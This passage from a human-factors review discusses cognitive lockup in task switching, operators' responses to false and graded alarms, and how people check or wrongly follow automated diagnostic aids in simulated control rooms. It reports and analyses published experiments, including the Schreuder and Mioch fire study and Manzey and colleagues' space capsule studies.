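Wickens and colleagues also wondered whether people resist switching because they are almost done. They wrote that data on this were lacking, but Conlon and Garland (1993) and Boehne and Paese (2000) had already found that people tend to finish projects even when it makes no economic sense, and that the tendency is strongest when a project is 90 percent complete. Meij found something similar with fires. Participants who had invested a lot in the first fire were more likely to stay with it if they were close to putting it out, and more likely to give it up if they were still far from the end.

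This second result is hard to explain by the sunk cost effect, the tendency to continue with something because of what one has already put into it. If past effort alone kept people on a task, they would have stayed in both cases. Meij suspected that a large investment made people feel short of time, and that this feeling made them more likely to stay with a task near its end but less likely to stay with one that was not.

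Schreuder and Mioch tested that idea by varying time pressure and completion separately. Their 46 participants, mostly students and staff or trainees at a Dutch research institute, fought simulated fires on a ship. To choose a treatment, a participant asked up to four yes-or-no questions, such as whether oil was burning, and followed a printed decision tree to one of seven actions. Each answer about an ordinary fire took four seconds, during which the participant could do nothing else. An answer about an urgent fire took one second. A wrong action shut the system down for seven seconds. Participants gained one point for putting out an ordinary fire and three for an urgent one, and lost the same number if the fire burned down. The highest scorer would win 20 euros.

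In eight of the 25 scenarios, an urgent fire broke out while the participant was working on an ordinary one. It appeared after either one or three of the ordinary fire's four questions, when that task was about 25 or 75 percent done. Under low time pressure, participants had 55 seconds for the ordinary fire, about two and a half times what they needed. Under high pressure, they had 20 or 25 seconds and needed at least 88 percent of that time. Each participant saw all four combinations of task progress and time pressure twice, and the other 17 scenarios disguised the pattern. Schreuder and Mioch gave the urgent fire a deadline of 13 or 17 seconds, so that anyone who finished the ordinary fire first would always lose the urgent one.

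Participants finished the ordinary fire first in 43 percent of scenarios when they were 75 percent done with it, compared with 11 percent when they were 25 percent done. They also took longer to turn to the urgent fire in the 75 percent condition, averaging 5.9 seconds compared with 4.1. When a fire broke out with nothing else going on, they responded in 1.1 seconds. Some of the extra delay may have occurred because they could not act while waiting for an answer, but that wait was equally long in both conditions.

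Time pressure did not affect how often people locked up or how long they took to switch. It also did not strengthen the effect of being nearly finished, which rules out Meij's explanation, at least for this task. Singh's (2025) review, *Failure to switch tasks due to cognitive lockup in airline pilots*, gives two incompatible accounts of this result. One passage says lockup rose significantly under high time constraints, but two later passages say time pressure alone made little difference. The later passages match Schreuder and Mioch's findings.

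People improved with experience. Lockup fell from 34 percent of scenarios on the first attempt to 21 percent on the second, and the average delay fell from 5.8 to 4.1 seconds. Being nearly finished still made a significant difference on the second attempt.

### The hidden deadline

A timer showed participants how long they had left to put out the first fire, but they had no timer for the urgent one. Schreuder and Mioch left it out deliberately, because participants who had nearly put out the first fire would have seen relatively more time remaining for the urgent one, and that alone might have encouraged them to finish. But without the second timer, participants had to guess whether they had time to put out both fires. Someone who wrongly guessed that they did, and so finished putting out the first fire, might still have made a reasonable decision.

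The table gives the score for a participant who has asked three of the four questions when the urgent fire appears.

| Time allowed for the first fire | Switch at once | Finish first, then save the urgent fire | Finish first, then lose the urgent fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 seconds | 4 | 4 | −2 |
| 25 seconds | 2 | 4 | −2 |

With 25 seconds, switching at once meant losing the ordinary fire, for a total of 3 − 1 = 2 points. If a participant believed that the chance of saving the urgent fire afterwards was q, finishing the ordinary fire first had an expected score of 4q − 2(1 − q) = 6q − 2, which is more than 2 when q is above two-thirds. A confident participant could therefore have stayed with the ordinary fire simply to earn more points. The prize may have made this gamble even more attractive, because it went only to the top scorer.

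With 55 seconds, participants had time to leave the ordinary fire, put out the urgent one and come back, so finishing the ordinary fire first could at best equal the score from switching. They still locked up about as often as under high pressure. The hidden deadline may explain some of the lockup under high pressure, but it cannot make staying the better choice under low pressure. It could also explain part of the improvement on the second attempt, since people who had watched an urgent fire burn down had learned that time was short.

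Schreuder and Mioch argue that the gamble makes their result on time pressure more convincing, because participants under high pressure had an additional reason to stay yet stayed no more often than the others. But pressure might also have made people quicker to abandon the first fire, cancelling out the additional reason to stay, and the experiment cannot rule this out. It was also sized to detect a medium-sized effect, so it could have missed a small one. Finally, every deadline was fixed, whereas a real fault can get worse at a changing rate.

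### A model of when people switch

Mioch and colleagues had by then written a model of lockup as part of a European project on pilot error. The aim was to let cockpit designers test a display on a simulated pilot. The simulated pilot has several goals, each with a priority that an expert sets in advance and that rises while the goal waits. It works on one goal at a time. A new goal takes over only when

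priority of the new goal > priority of the current goal + switch cost

Suppose the operator on the ship is repairing the cooling pump, which has a priority of 5, and the switch cost is 3. The generator alarm creates a new goal with a priority of 6, which rises by 0.5 every second. Without a switch cost, the operator would turn to the generator immediately because its priority is already higher. With the switch cost, the generator's priority has to pass 8, which takes 4 seconds. If it rose by only 0.01 a second, the same switch cost would delay the operator by 200 seconds. A modest reluctance to switch can therefore do the most harm when a fault becomes urgent gradually.

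Singh illustrates the model with a pilot who is watching a thunderstorm near the destination when an engine fails. The pilot recognises the failure but keeps watching the storm, and turns to the engine only after its priority has risen far enough. The lockup is the interval between recognising the failure and acting on it, so the model describes people like Meij's participants, who had seen the second fire, better than people who never look for another problem.

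The switch cost itself depends on the situation:

switch cost = starting cost × (time pressure + number of active goals)

Time pressure is the time the current task needs divided by the time available for it, and counts as zero if it is below 0.75. With a starting cost of 1.5 and two active goals, the switch cost is 3, as in the example. A third active goal raises it to 4.5, and the operator takes 7 seconds to switch instead of 4. With two active goals and a pump repair that needs 90 percent of the time available, the switch cost is 4.35 and the switch takes 6.7 seconds.

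Mioch and colleagues took most of these values from earlier literature and were still testing them when they published the model. The later fire experiment, on which Mioch also worked, does not support the choice of variables. Time pressure raises the switch cost in the model but made no difference to participants. The share of the task already completed made a large difference, but it is not in the formula. The number of active goals is also a doubtful variable, because the formula makes people with more goals more reluctant to switch, whereas the overloaded participants in the naval study switched too often.

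The basic rule could still hold with a different formula for the cost. For example, if the cost rose as the current task neared its end, the model would reproduce the difference between 11 and 43 percent. But a model adjusted to fit one experiment would still need to predict the results of another before a designer could rely on it.

### When staying is reasonable

A switch cost is a bias only when it is larger than the time and effort that switching really takes. People need some resistance to switching, because someone who abandoned the current task at every new event would finish very little. *The Dynamics of Stability and Flexibility* (2025) describes multitasking as a trade-off between resisting interference and being ready to adapt to change.

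Being close to the end can be a good reason to stay. Suppose the current repair needs r more minutes and the new fault needs t minutes. Leaving the current repair adds s minutes for picking it up again later. If each fault does harm at a steady rate until someone repairs it, finishing the current repair first is better when

harm per minute from the new fault / harm per minute from the current fault < (t + s) / r

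The less work remains on the current repair, the more reason an operator has to finish it before turning to a new fault. Suppose the new fault takes 4 minutes to repair, and interrupting the current repair adds 1 minute to it. If the current repair has 1 minute left, the operator should finish it unless the new fault does more than five times as much harm per minute as the current one. If it has 4 minutes left, the operator should switch if the new fault does more than 1.25 times as much harm per minute.

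A fixed deadline limits how long the operator can safely stay with the first fault. If the generator will fail in 5 minutes and takes 2 minutes to repair, the operator can spend up to 3 more minutes on the pump. After that, the operator will lose the generator, however close the pump is to running again. In Schreuder and Mioch's study, anyone who finished the first fire was always too late to save the urgent one. People who finished anyway may have been applying a habit that works well for ordinary tasks, where a short delay to the next one does little harm.

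The ship operators who declined to stabilise new faults are harder to defend on these grounds. They could have gained time by briefly interrupting the diagnosis to stabilise the new fault, then resumed it. Unless stabilising seriously disrupted their concentration, they had little to gain by continuing the diagnosis without a break.

### Differences between people

Jipp (2016), a researcher at the German Aerospace Center, asked why some people lock up much more than others. In *Reaction Times to Consecutive Automation Failures*, 85 participants monitored automated aircraft functions. Some faced only one failure, and others faced two in succession. EHS Today, a magazine on workplace safety, describes the participants as students aged 18 to 39 and the displays as similar to those of an Airbus A320. The autopilot failed first, then an engine.

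Participants reacted more slowly to the second failure than to the first. Jipp had also given them standard tests of working memory (the ability to hold information in mind and use it) and sustained attention (the ability to stay alert over a long period). Those who scored higher on either reacted slightly faster to the first failure, and their advantage was larger for the second.

This delay is less clearly a case of cognitive lockup than the one Meij found. Engine and autopilot failures look different and require different responses, so reaction times could have depended on the kind of failure as well as its position in the sequence. Some participants may also have reacted slowly because they had not yet seen the second failure. The differences between participants are more informative, because everyone who faced both failures faced the same two.

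Jipp's finding that people with more working memory coped better with a second failure may support the capacity explanation that Meij rejected, in which the first failure uses up capacity needed for the second. But Jipp's measure of working memory included flexibility in executive functioning, which covers the ability to switch between tasks. High scorers might therefore have had more capacity left for the second failure, or might have been readier to leave the first. Meij and Jipp could both be right, because Meij varied the difficulty of the task while Jipp compared people. Making a fault somewhat harder may not matter to most people, while those with the weakest memory or attention still struggle with two faults.

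Jipp recommends considering these abilities when selecting operators, and training those who score low. The fire experiment gives some reason to try training everyone. Its participants locked up about 38 percent less often the second time they met a scenario, after half an hour at most and with the same memory and attention. Nobody retested them later or on a different task, so they may have learned only that urgent fires in this game burn down quickly.

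## Experiments on false alarms

None of the fires in Meij's experiments, or in Schreuder and Mioch's, was a false alarm. In a control room many alarms are false, so an operator who handles alarms one at a time will spend some of that time looking for faults that do not exist. In the first experiment of *Fault management in supervisory control*, Kerstholt and Passenier had 39 students on maritime courses diagnose disturbances in a simulated ship. Several disturbances could occur together, and any of them might turn out to be a false alarm.

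False alarms made participants take longer to solve problems and changed how often they sampled the subsystems. Participants also tended to deal with disturbances one after another. Kerstholt and Passenier call this tunnel vision and give it as one reason participants coped poorly when a fault spread.

The longer solving time has at least two possible explanations. A false alarm may take longer to settle than a real fault because there is no cause to find. Or the possibility of a false alarm may slow people down on every disturbance, because they first have to establish that something is wrong. The second effect would also delay the repair of real faults, whereas the first would add time only when a false alarm occurs.

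The experiment does not show that false alarms cause lockup either. Participants in the 1996 ship experiment also worked through disturbances one after another, and that study was not about false alarms. But false alarms can make this habit more harmful, because the time spent checking each one delays the response to whatever comes next. If an operator must turn to the generator within three minutes but spends four dismissing a false cooling alarm, the operator will lose the generator even after judging both alarms correctly.

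### Compliance and reliance

Meyer (2001, 2004) distinguished compliance (acting when an alarm sounds) from reliance (taking no action while it is silent) and linked each to a different kind of error. False alarms give an operator reason to doubt the alarm only when it sounds, while missed faults give reason to doubt it only when it is silent.

The difference affects how much time the operator has for other systems. Suppose the ship's fuel alarm often sounds when there is no leak but never misses a real one. If Meyer is right, the operator may respond slowly to the alarm but can still leave the fuel unchecked between alarms. If false alarms also reduce reliance, the operator will keep opening the fuel display while the alarm is silent and have less time for the engine.

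Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students who used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a gauge. They had to press a key if the gauge's value left a permitted range. The gauge was deliberately hard to read, and the range changed every 30 seconds. One group had no aid, and another had an aid that announced every failure correctly. The third group's aid caught all 40 failures but raised false alarms in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The fourth group's aid raised no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. Both imperfect aids were therefore right in 60 percent of trials.

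False alarms reduced compliance. Participants whose aid raised false alarms took 1.69 seconds to respond to failures it correctly announced, compared with 0.41 seconds for participants with the perfect aid. Participants with no aid took 0.91 seconds on the corresponding trials, so they responded faster than those who received a true alarm from the aid that also raised false ones. Despite their slower responses, participants with that aid still accepted 35 percent of its false alarms. Missed failures did not reduce compliance in this way. Participants whose aid missed most failures responded in 0.37 seconds when it did sound an alarm.

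To measure reliance, Dixon and colleagues looked at tracking error in the seconds before any failure or alert, when a participant who trusted the aid's silence would have ignored the gauge. The error averaged 243 for people whose aid gave false alarms, 182 for those whose aid missed failures, and between 98 and 131 for those with a perfect aid or none. With no more than eight people in each group, the difference between the two imperfect aids could have been due to chance, but the difference between the false-alarm aid and the perfect aid was unlikely to be. Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms damage reliance as well as compliance.

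They offer several explanations. People notice false alarms more readily than misses, so false alarms may lower their trust in the aid as a whole. Participants may also have looked at the gauge early to prepare for the next alert. This would have made sense because the aid with false alarms sounded in 72 of the 80 trials, always between 5 and 12 seconds after the trial began. Someone who is nearly certain an alarm is coming has a reason to look early, and that reason has little to do with distrusting the aid when it is silent. Operators whose alarms sound a few times a day would not have that reason.

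Missed faults can also harm performance. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, recorded the eye movements of people flying a simulated drone with aids that were 60 percent reliable. Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey (2014), in *Operators' Adaptation to Imperfect Automation*, note that the people whose aid missed faults looked at the monitored instruments more than people without an aid did, but monitored them less well. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* also found that alerts that missed events harmed performance, which conflicts with Dixon and colleagues' view that false alarms are the more harmful error.

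Onnasch and colleagues had 65 engineering students monitor engine gauges alongside two other tasks. Four groups had alarms that caught between 69 and 94 percent of failures, and a fifth had no alarm. In every group with an alarm, the participants and alarm together did better at monitoring than the participants without one. With the least reliable alarm, though, participants had to give the gauges more attention, and one of their other tasks suffered. Wickens and Dixon (2007) had earlier estimated from 22 studies that an aid is worse than none when its reliability falls below about 70 percent, with a confidence interval from 65 to 75. Onnasch and colleagues' result suggests that this threshold depends on which tasks are counted, because an alarm of that quality can still improve the detection of the faults it covers while making the operator worse at another task.

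### Obeying, ignoring and checking alarms

Experiments differ on how many false alarms produce the cry-wolf effect. Getty and colleagues (1995) found that people mostly answered quickly when at least 39 percent of alarms were real, but became slow at 25 percent. Bliss and colleagues (1995) found a more gradual change. For most participants, the share of alarms they answered roughly matched the share that were real, a pattern called probability matching. Only about one in ten answered nearly all or nearly none.

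Manzey and colleagues suspected that the effects of false alarms depend largely on whether people can check the alarms. They ran four experiments with 256 students in a simulated chemical plant. Participants calculated orders for chemicals while an alarm system inspected containers of the finished product, about six a minute. The system showed a red light if it detected a fault and a green light if it didn't, and participants had five seconds to respond. Throughout, it caught 80 percent of faulty containers and raised false alarms on 40 percent of good ones. Manzey and colleagues varied only the base rate of faulty containers, so that the share of alarms that were real ranged from 10 to 90 percent.

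Participants earned two points for each correct decision about a container, lost two for each wrong one, and earned 1.5 for each completed order. Before the main task, they practised with the alarm system and then saw figures on how often it was right. The experiments differed in whether participants could check an alarm, how long a check took, and how much other work they had. The table gives the most common response to a red light.

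| Share of alarms that were real | No check possible | 8-second check | 14-second check | 8-second check and an extra task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Ignore | Check | Check | Ignore |
| 30% | Ignore all, or obey some | Check | Check | Check |
| 50% | Obey some | Check | Check | Check |
| 70% | Obey | Check | Check | Obey |
| 90% | Obey | Obey | Obey | Obey |

Participants who had no way to check the alarms could not tell true ones from false ones, so their best strategy was to obey every alarm if most were real and ignore every alarm if most were false. Most participants with reliable alarms obeyed nearly all of them. Of the 35 participants whose alarms were real half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, an extreme cry-wolf effect. Another 16 obeyed some and ignored others, and three obeyed nearly all.

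Obeying some alarms at random was a poor compromise. When 30 percent of alarms were real, the participants who did this obeyed 47 percent of all alarms. Choosing at random at that rate gives the right decision 51 percent of the time, whereas ignoring every alarm gives it 70 percent of the time. Manzey and colleagues think these participants were reluctant to do nothing while an alarm was showing. The experiment treated a missed fault and a false alarm as equally bad, but in a real plant a missed fault usually does far more harm, so the reluctance might be wise there.

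In the second experiment, the chance to check alarms almost eliminated the cry-wolf effect. Participants could open a picture of the container's temperature, which was always accurate. No participant whose alarms were mostly false ignored 90 percent or more of them, and even when 90 percent were false, participants checked most of them. They were much less inclined to check when 90 percent were real, although the chance of being wrong without a check was the same. They seem to have minded missing a fault more than reworking a good container. Manzey and colleagues suggest that the chemical plant scenario may have encouraged this, or that people find it more excusable to err by following an alarm than by ignoring one.

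As a result, participants made the most accurate decisions when false alarms were most common. They decided correctly on 98 percent of alarms when only 10 percent were real, compared with 82 percent when 70 percent were real and 87 percent when 90 percent were real. The last group would have been correct on 90 percent of alarms if they had obeyed every one.

The same experiment is evidence against Dixon and colleagues' claim about reliance. When 90 percent of red lights were false alarms, 98 percent of green lights were correct, and participants checked almost none of the green lights. They still trusted the green light despite the many false alarms. When only 93 percent of green lights were correct, participants checked about 40 percent of them, even though more of the red lights were now real. However, a green light is an explicit message, and participants had seen figures for the accuracy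 of both lights. Operators who have no such figures, and whose system gives no signal when it detects nothing, may find it harder to distinguish false alarms from misses.

Cross-checking does not explain every failure to heed a warning. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?*, an experiment with road scenes, participants ignored both reliable and unreliable warning sounds. Perhaps they had little use for the warnings because they could always see the road.

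### What checking costs

A check that always gives the right answer never spoils a correct diagnosis, so its only drawback is the time it takes. Manzey and colleagues' participants completed about 75 orders per block of 100 containers when they could not check and about 61 when they could, in the conditions where half the alarms or fewer were real. At 1.5 points an order, they lost roughly 21 points per block.

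The value of checking depended on how uncertain the alarms were. When 10 percent were real, a participant saw about 42 alarms per block. Ignoring them all would have been correct for 90 percent, so checking gained only three or four correct decisions, worth about 13 points. When half were real, a participant saw about 53 alarms per block, and checking gained about 20 correct decisions, worth about 80 points. These figures are rough because the two experiments used different people and the 14 lost orders are an average over three conditions. Still, participants seem to have been right to check the most uncertain alarms and to have wasted time on those that were nearly always false.

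In the third experiment, participants had to inspect both temperature and pressure to check an alarm, which took about 14 seconds instead of 8. They checked slightly less often overall, but only three of the 60 ignored more than 80 percent of alarms.

Giving participants more to do had a larger effect. In the fourth experiment, they also had to exchange the plant's coolant by opening and closing valves in the right order. They ignored most alarms when 10 percent were real and obeyed most when 70 percent were. Under the points system, this was closer to the best policy than checking every alarm. The extra task also brought back the cry-wolf effect, with three of the 12 people in the 10 percent condition ignoring more than 90 percent of alarms. A busy operator may therefore stop checking unreliable alarms even if the check is quick.

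Air traffic controllers report a similar mixture of checking and ignoring. In *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, Diack, Blundell and Li examined 315 warnings of imminent conflict between aircraft from an air traffic system in West Africa and found that 313 were false. In 229 cases, the system had compared a single aircraft with a second track of itself. Of 26 controllers who answered a survey, 19 said they analysed a warning before acknowledging it, and seven said they suppressed such warnings because there were so many. The warnings came about once a day, so looking into each one took little time overall. Even so, 19 of the controllers said that false warnings increased their workload.

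These experiments did not measure how long an operator will persist with a check that gives no clear answer. In the chemical plant, every check gave a conclusive picture or reading within seconds, so participants only had to decide whether to start one. Kerstholt and Passenier's students had to diagnose each disturbance. An operator who suspects a drifting sensor also has to decide when to stop looking, and lockup is a danger mainly at that point. A control room could reproduce some of the chemical plant's advantage by giving operators a short test for each alarm and a rule for handling unclear results.

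### Graded alarms

Designers can also reduce the need to check by making the alarm show how likely a fault is. An ordinary alarm makes the same sound whether water is slightly above its normal temperature range or close to boiling. A graded alarm, or likelihood alarm, has several thresholds and might show "possible fault" at the lower temperature and "probable fault" at the higher one.

Suppose 40 of the ship's last 100 cooling alarms were real. A graded alarm might have labelled 30 of the 100 as probable, of which 27 were real, and 70 as possible, of which 13 were real. An operator with time to spare could act at once on the probable faults and check the others, which would save 30 checks but lead to three needless repairs. An operator too busy to check anything could act on the probable faults and ignore the rest. This operator would be right 84 times in 100, compared with 60 for ignoring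 every alarm, but would leave 13 real faults unattended, which the milder label would have made more likely.

Ordinary alarms encourage people to ignore alarms, which harms safety, or to check all of them, which slows other work. In *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, Wiczorek and Manzey tested graded alarms as a remedy for both habits. Manzey and colleagues report that graded alarms improved decisions significantly when participants had no other information to consult. The benefit should be largest in that case, since a participant who can look at the container learns more from looking than from any label.

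The number of alert levels also seems to matter, though the evidence is limited. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* found no advantage for three levels over two. A more recent experiment, *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, compared a plain alarm, a four-level alarm and an automated decision for subway baggage inspection, with aids that were 70, 80 or 90 percent reliable. It had usable data from only six people at each level of reliability, too few to establish which format suits which level.

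Raising an alarm's threshold may work as well as grading the alarm in stages. *Do we really need more stages?* compared several alarms in a dual-task experiment against an ordinary alarm with a low threshold, which sounds at the slightest deviation. Participants and alarm together were better at telling faults from normal conditions when the alarm had four stages, and also when it was an ordinary alarm with a higher threshold. Participants using the higher-threshold alarm missed the fewest faults, although the alarm itself missed more than the others did.

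This is probably because people were more willing to act on an alarm that was seldom false. If an alarm detects 95 percent of faults but its operator acts on only 60 percent of its alarms, together they deal with 57 percent of faults. If the alarm detects 80 percent and the operator acts on 90 percent of its alarms, they deal with 72 percent. Sorkin and Woods had predicted something similar when they calculated that the best threshold for an alarm alone differs from the best threshold for the alarm and its operator together.

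Raising the threshold would be a mistake where operators already check nearly every alarm, as Manzey and colleagues' participants did when they had only one other task. These participants caught almost all the faults that a very unreliable alarm signalled, and an alarm with a higher threshold would have signalled fewer. A higher threshold is easiest to justify on a busy watch, or for an alarm in a remote compartment where the operator has nothing to check it against.

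## Experiments in which the automated diagnosis is wrong

A red light in the chemical plant indicated only that a container might be faulty, whereas a diagnostic aid also gives the cause. Sassen, Buiël and Hoegee (1994), in *A laboratory evaluation of a human operator support system*, suggested that such an aid might make operators perform worse. They may have too little to think about if they only have to follow its advice, or too much if they have to understand and check it, because the aid is then one more system to supervise.

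In one experiment, researchers built a program that detected faults in a simulated nuclear power plant and worked out their causes and consequences. One group of operators used the program, while a control group did the same task in a model of an ordinary control room. The operators with the program were better at diagnosing malfunctions that had several causes at once or that they had not practised in training.

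Simultaneous faults and unpractised faults are hard to diagnose without an aid, because two faults together can produce symptoms that match neither, and people have no remembered answer for a fault they haven't practised. For the same reasons, operators are probably least able to tell that an aid is wrong in these cases. Comparing people with and without an aid measures its overall benefit, but to learn what people do with a wrong diagnosis, experimenters have to plant one, preferably after the aid has been right long enough for people to depend on it.

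### A wrong diagnosis after 18 right ones

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, included a wrong automated diagnosis in a simulation of a space capsule's life-support system. The system had five subsystems, which controlled oxygen, nitrogen, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity. Nine faults could occur, all in the oxygen or nitrogen subsystem. For example, a valve could leak, block or stick open, or a sensor could fail.

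When a fault occurred, an alarm lit up and a clock started. The participant had to find the cause, order the matching repair, and control the affected subsystem by hand until the repair was complete. A repair took 60 seconds. After a wrong order, the alarm stayed on and manual control continued until the right repair was complete, so a wrong diagnosis could occupy the participant for more than a minute. Participants also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appeared about twice a minute.

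The readings stayed hidden until a participant clicked on them, and then remained visible for ten seconds, so the computer's log showed which readings each person had opened before ordering a repair. Two to four readings were enough to identify most faults. For the hardest ones, participants also had to intervene in the system and watch what happened, because the readings alone fitted two different faults.

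The participants were 56 engineering students in four groups of 14. The first group had no aid. The second group's aid named the fault, the third's also listed the actions to take, and the fourth's carried out those actions once the student had confirmed the diagnosis. The experiment ran for five blocks of 40 minutes, and everyone worked unaided in the first and last. In the three blocks between, the aids correctly diagnosed 18 faults, then misdiagnosed a 19th at the end of the fourth block. Manzey and colleagues had told the students that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and had warned them to check every diagnosis before ordering a repair.

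In the first block, when nobody used an aid, the groups correctly diagnosed between 81 and 87 percent of faults. While the aids were right, they raised this to almost 100 percent, compared with 91 percent for the group without one. The table compares the three aids.

| What the aid did | Average time to identify a fault | Average time oxygen was out of range | Followed the wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
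| Named the fault | 28.3 seconds | 142.5 seconds | 6 of 14 |
| Also listed the actions | 28.5 seconds | 137.6 seconds | 7 of 14 |
| Also carried them out | 20.9 seconds | 103.1 seconds | 5 of 14 |

Of the 42 aided students, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 found the true fault, so it was not unusually difficult to find. Many of the 18 would presumably have found it too without the aid.

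The aids were still useful. If the 24 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis all went on to find the true fault, the aided students correctly diagnosed nearly 98 percent of the 19 faults, compared with about 91 percent for the unaided group. An aid working alone would have correctly diagnosed 18 of the 19, or just under 95 percent. The students' checking improved on that, even though some of them accepted the wrong diagnosis, because they hardly ever rejected a right one.

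### Looking but not seeing

According to the log, most of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had checked it fully. Eleven had opened every reading they needed to reject it and then ordered the wrong repair, while the other seven had left out part of the check. During the three blocks with aids, students opened 93.5 percent of the readings they needed to confirm each diagnosis. Over time they cut back only on readings that were useful but not essential, which Manzey and colleagues regard as a sensible way to save effort.

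When the aid was right, the students who caught its mistake and those who missed it spent about the same time on each reading. When the diagnosis was wrong, those who caught it slowed down sharply, as one would expect of people who have noticed that a number does not fit. Those who missed it kept their usual pace.

Manzey and colleagues describe this as "looking but not seeing". The person looks at the right information but does not attend to it, and so misses the contradiction. They compare it to inattentional blindness, in which people miss something they are looking straight at. On the ship, an operator might read that the cooling pump has failed, open the cooling display as the procedure requires, glance at a figure that shows the pump turning at full speed, and start the spare. If asked a moment later, the operator might sincerely answer that the pump had stopped.

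An operator who notices the contradiction and decides to believe the aid makes a different mistake. Manzey and colleagues doubt that the 11 students did this, or that they misunderstood what they read, because the students were well trained and the readings clearly contradicted the diagnosis. But the time spent on each reading cannot show whether a student noticed the contradiction, because one who saw a low flow and immediately dismissed it as a glitch would also have moved on quickly.

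They therefore ran a second experiment with 88 engineering students, all using the aid that carried out repairs. The aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session. As soon as the student accepted or rejected it, the simulation stopped and the student answered questions about what the aid had proposed, which readings they had opened, and how the critical readings compared.

Eleven students followed the wrong diagnosis. Six of them had not opened all the readings they needed to check it. Of the five who had, four could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of these four remembered a normal nitrogen flow, as the aid's diagnosis implied, although the display had shown a much lower one. The fourth could not recall how two of the readings compared. Only one of the 11 knew that the readings contradicted the aid, and he could give no clear reason for following it. Of the 77 students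 who rejected the diagnosis, only four had trouble recalling the readings.

The answers are good evidence against a deliberate decision to side with the aid, but weaker evidence about what happened instead. A student who remembered a normal flow may never have taken the number in, may have misread it because the diagnosis had led them to expect a normal flow, or may have forgotten it and reconstructed it from the diagnosis. The students who caught the mistake also had more reason to remember the reading, since it was why they had rejected the aid's diagnosis. Four people is also a small sample for establishing a new kind of error, although Manzey and colleagues point to a similar result among pilots, who looked at a display of their flight computer's mode and still mistook the mode.

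In earlier studies of the same kind of task, more of the errors were due to incomplete checking. According to Manzey and colleagues, 21 percent of participants followed a wrong diagnosis in one experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), and 75 percent did in another by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008). In those experiments, few people who had made a complete check followed the wrong diagnosis. The two rates also differ so widely that they give reason not to apply any single figure to a real control room.

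If looking without seeing is common, a company cannot judge how well its operators cross-check from a log of the displays they open. In the first experiment, students who caught the mistake and students who missed it did not differ reliably in how many of the necessary readings they opened. They did differ in how long they spent on each reading, but only once the aid was wrong, so this measure would not have identified in advance the students who would miss the mistake.

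### Harder checks and aids that do more

The students checked less thoroughly when checking took more work. They completed 97.6 percent of the necessary steps for faults that two readings could confirm, 93.1 percent for faults that needed three or four, and 91.1 percent for faults that also required an intervention. The drop from 93.1 to 91.1 percent came mostly from students whose aid carried out the repairs. They usually opened the readings but tended to skip the interventions. Manzey and colleagues suggest that because these students never had to act on the system after a diagnosis, they had got used to not acting on it, even to check whether the diagnosis was right.

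The same students were the quickest to accept a diagnosis, even though all three aids gave the same help in finding the fault. They nevertheless followed the wrong diagnosis slightly less often than the others, though the difference among the groups could easily have arisen by chance. The wrong diagnosis may not have been a fair test of this weakness. Most of the students who followed it had opened all the readings, so they had trouble taking the readings in, and a less helpful aid would not have helped with that.

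Other experiments have given conflicting results on whether more automated aids do more harm when they are wrong. Manzey and colleagues cite Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007), who compared several aids for command-and-control decisions and found that wrong advice reduced accuracy most when the aid recommended a specific best choice. Pilots given wrong icing advice also did worse with an aid that recommended a response than with one that only described the ice. Lorenz and colleagues (2002) found the opposite in an earlier version of the space capsule task. People spent longer checking the diagnoses of the most automated aid, which acted by itself unless they vetoed it. But that aid always waited a fixed time for a veto, so agreeing early could not speed up the repair, whereas students in the 2012 experiments could start the repair at once by confirming the diagnosis.

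The case against fuller automation is stronger when the automation stops working altogether. Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues (2015), in *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation*, compared four levels of automation in a simplified chemical process, from fully manual to fully automatic. More automation kept the process closer to its targets in normal operation, but led to poorer situation awareness and poorer control after a fault. They also tested a design in which operators chose which tasks to hand over. It did better in normal operation than an intermediate level at which the operator approved every action, but no better after a fault.

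In that experiment, the failure was in the automation that controlled the plant. People who don't control a plant by hand lose practice at it or never acquire the skill, whereas people who check diagnoses keep practising diagnosis. The last block of the space capsule experiment fits this account. Once the aids were gone, all three groups diagnosed faults at least as well as they had at the start. But the students whose aid had carried out the repairs had become slightly worse at keeping the oxygen in range by hand, while the other aided students had improved.

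### Wrong advice and missing advice

An aid can also fail by giving no diagnosis. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) compared the two failures in another simulated process. An aid first diagnosed several faults correctly. It then gave one group a wrong diagnosis, without warning, and gave a second group no diagnosis. A third group had no aid.

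While the aid was right, people with it were faster and more accurate than people without it, and had a lower workload. A wrong diagnosis and a missing one both made all three measures worse, but the wrong one reduced accuracy much more. People who lost the aid took longer and became modestly less accurate.

When an aid gives no diagnosis, the operator knows they have to find the cause themselves. A wrong diagnosis looks the same as a right one, so the operator first has to realize that the cause is still unknown. Studies of alarms have mostly found a similar ranking, with false alarms doing more damage than missed faults. But false alarms do harm largely by making people doubt the alarm, whereas a wrong diagnosis does harm because people believe it.

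If a missing diagnosis does less harm than a wrong one, an aid should sometimes report "cause unknown" instead of a doubtful guess. Wickens and colleagues recommend that an aid indicate when it is less confident. This would help if the aid is less confident when it is more likely to be wrong, for instance when the symptoms fit two faults almost equally well. But if a broken speed sensor sends the aid a reading of zero, the reading fits a failed pump perfectly, and the aid would report a pump failure with full confidence.

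The form of the advice also seems to affect how readily people follow it. *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (2023) tested visual cues on an augmented reality headset with people searching for a target. They made errors on about 30 percent of trials without a cue, about 60 percent with a wrong cue shown as an icon, and about 92 percent with wrong cues that marked a location. Because people would have made some of these errors without a cue, the researchers attributed only half of the icon errors to automation bias, but most of the location errors.

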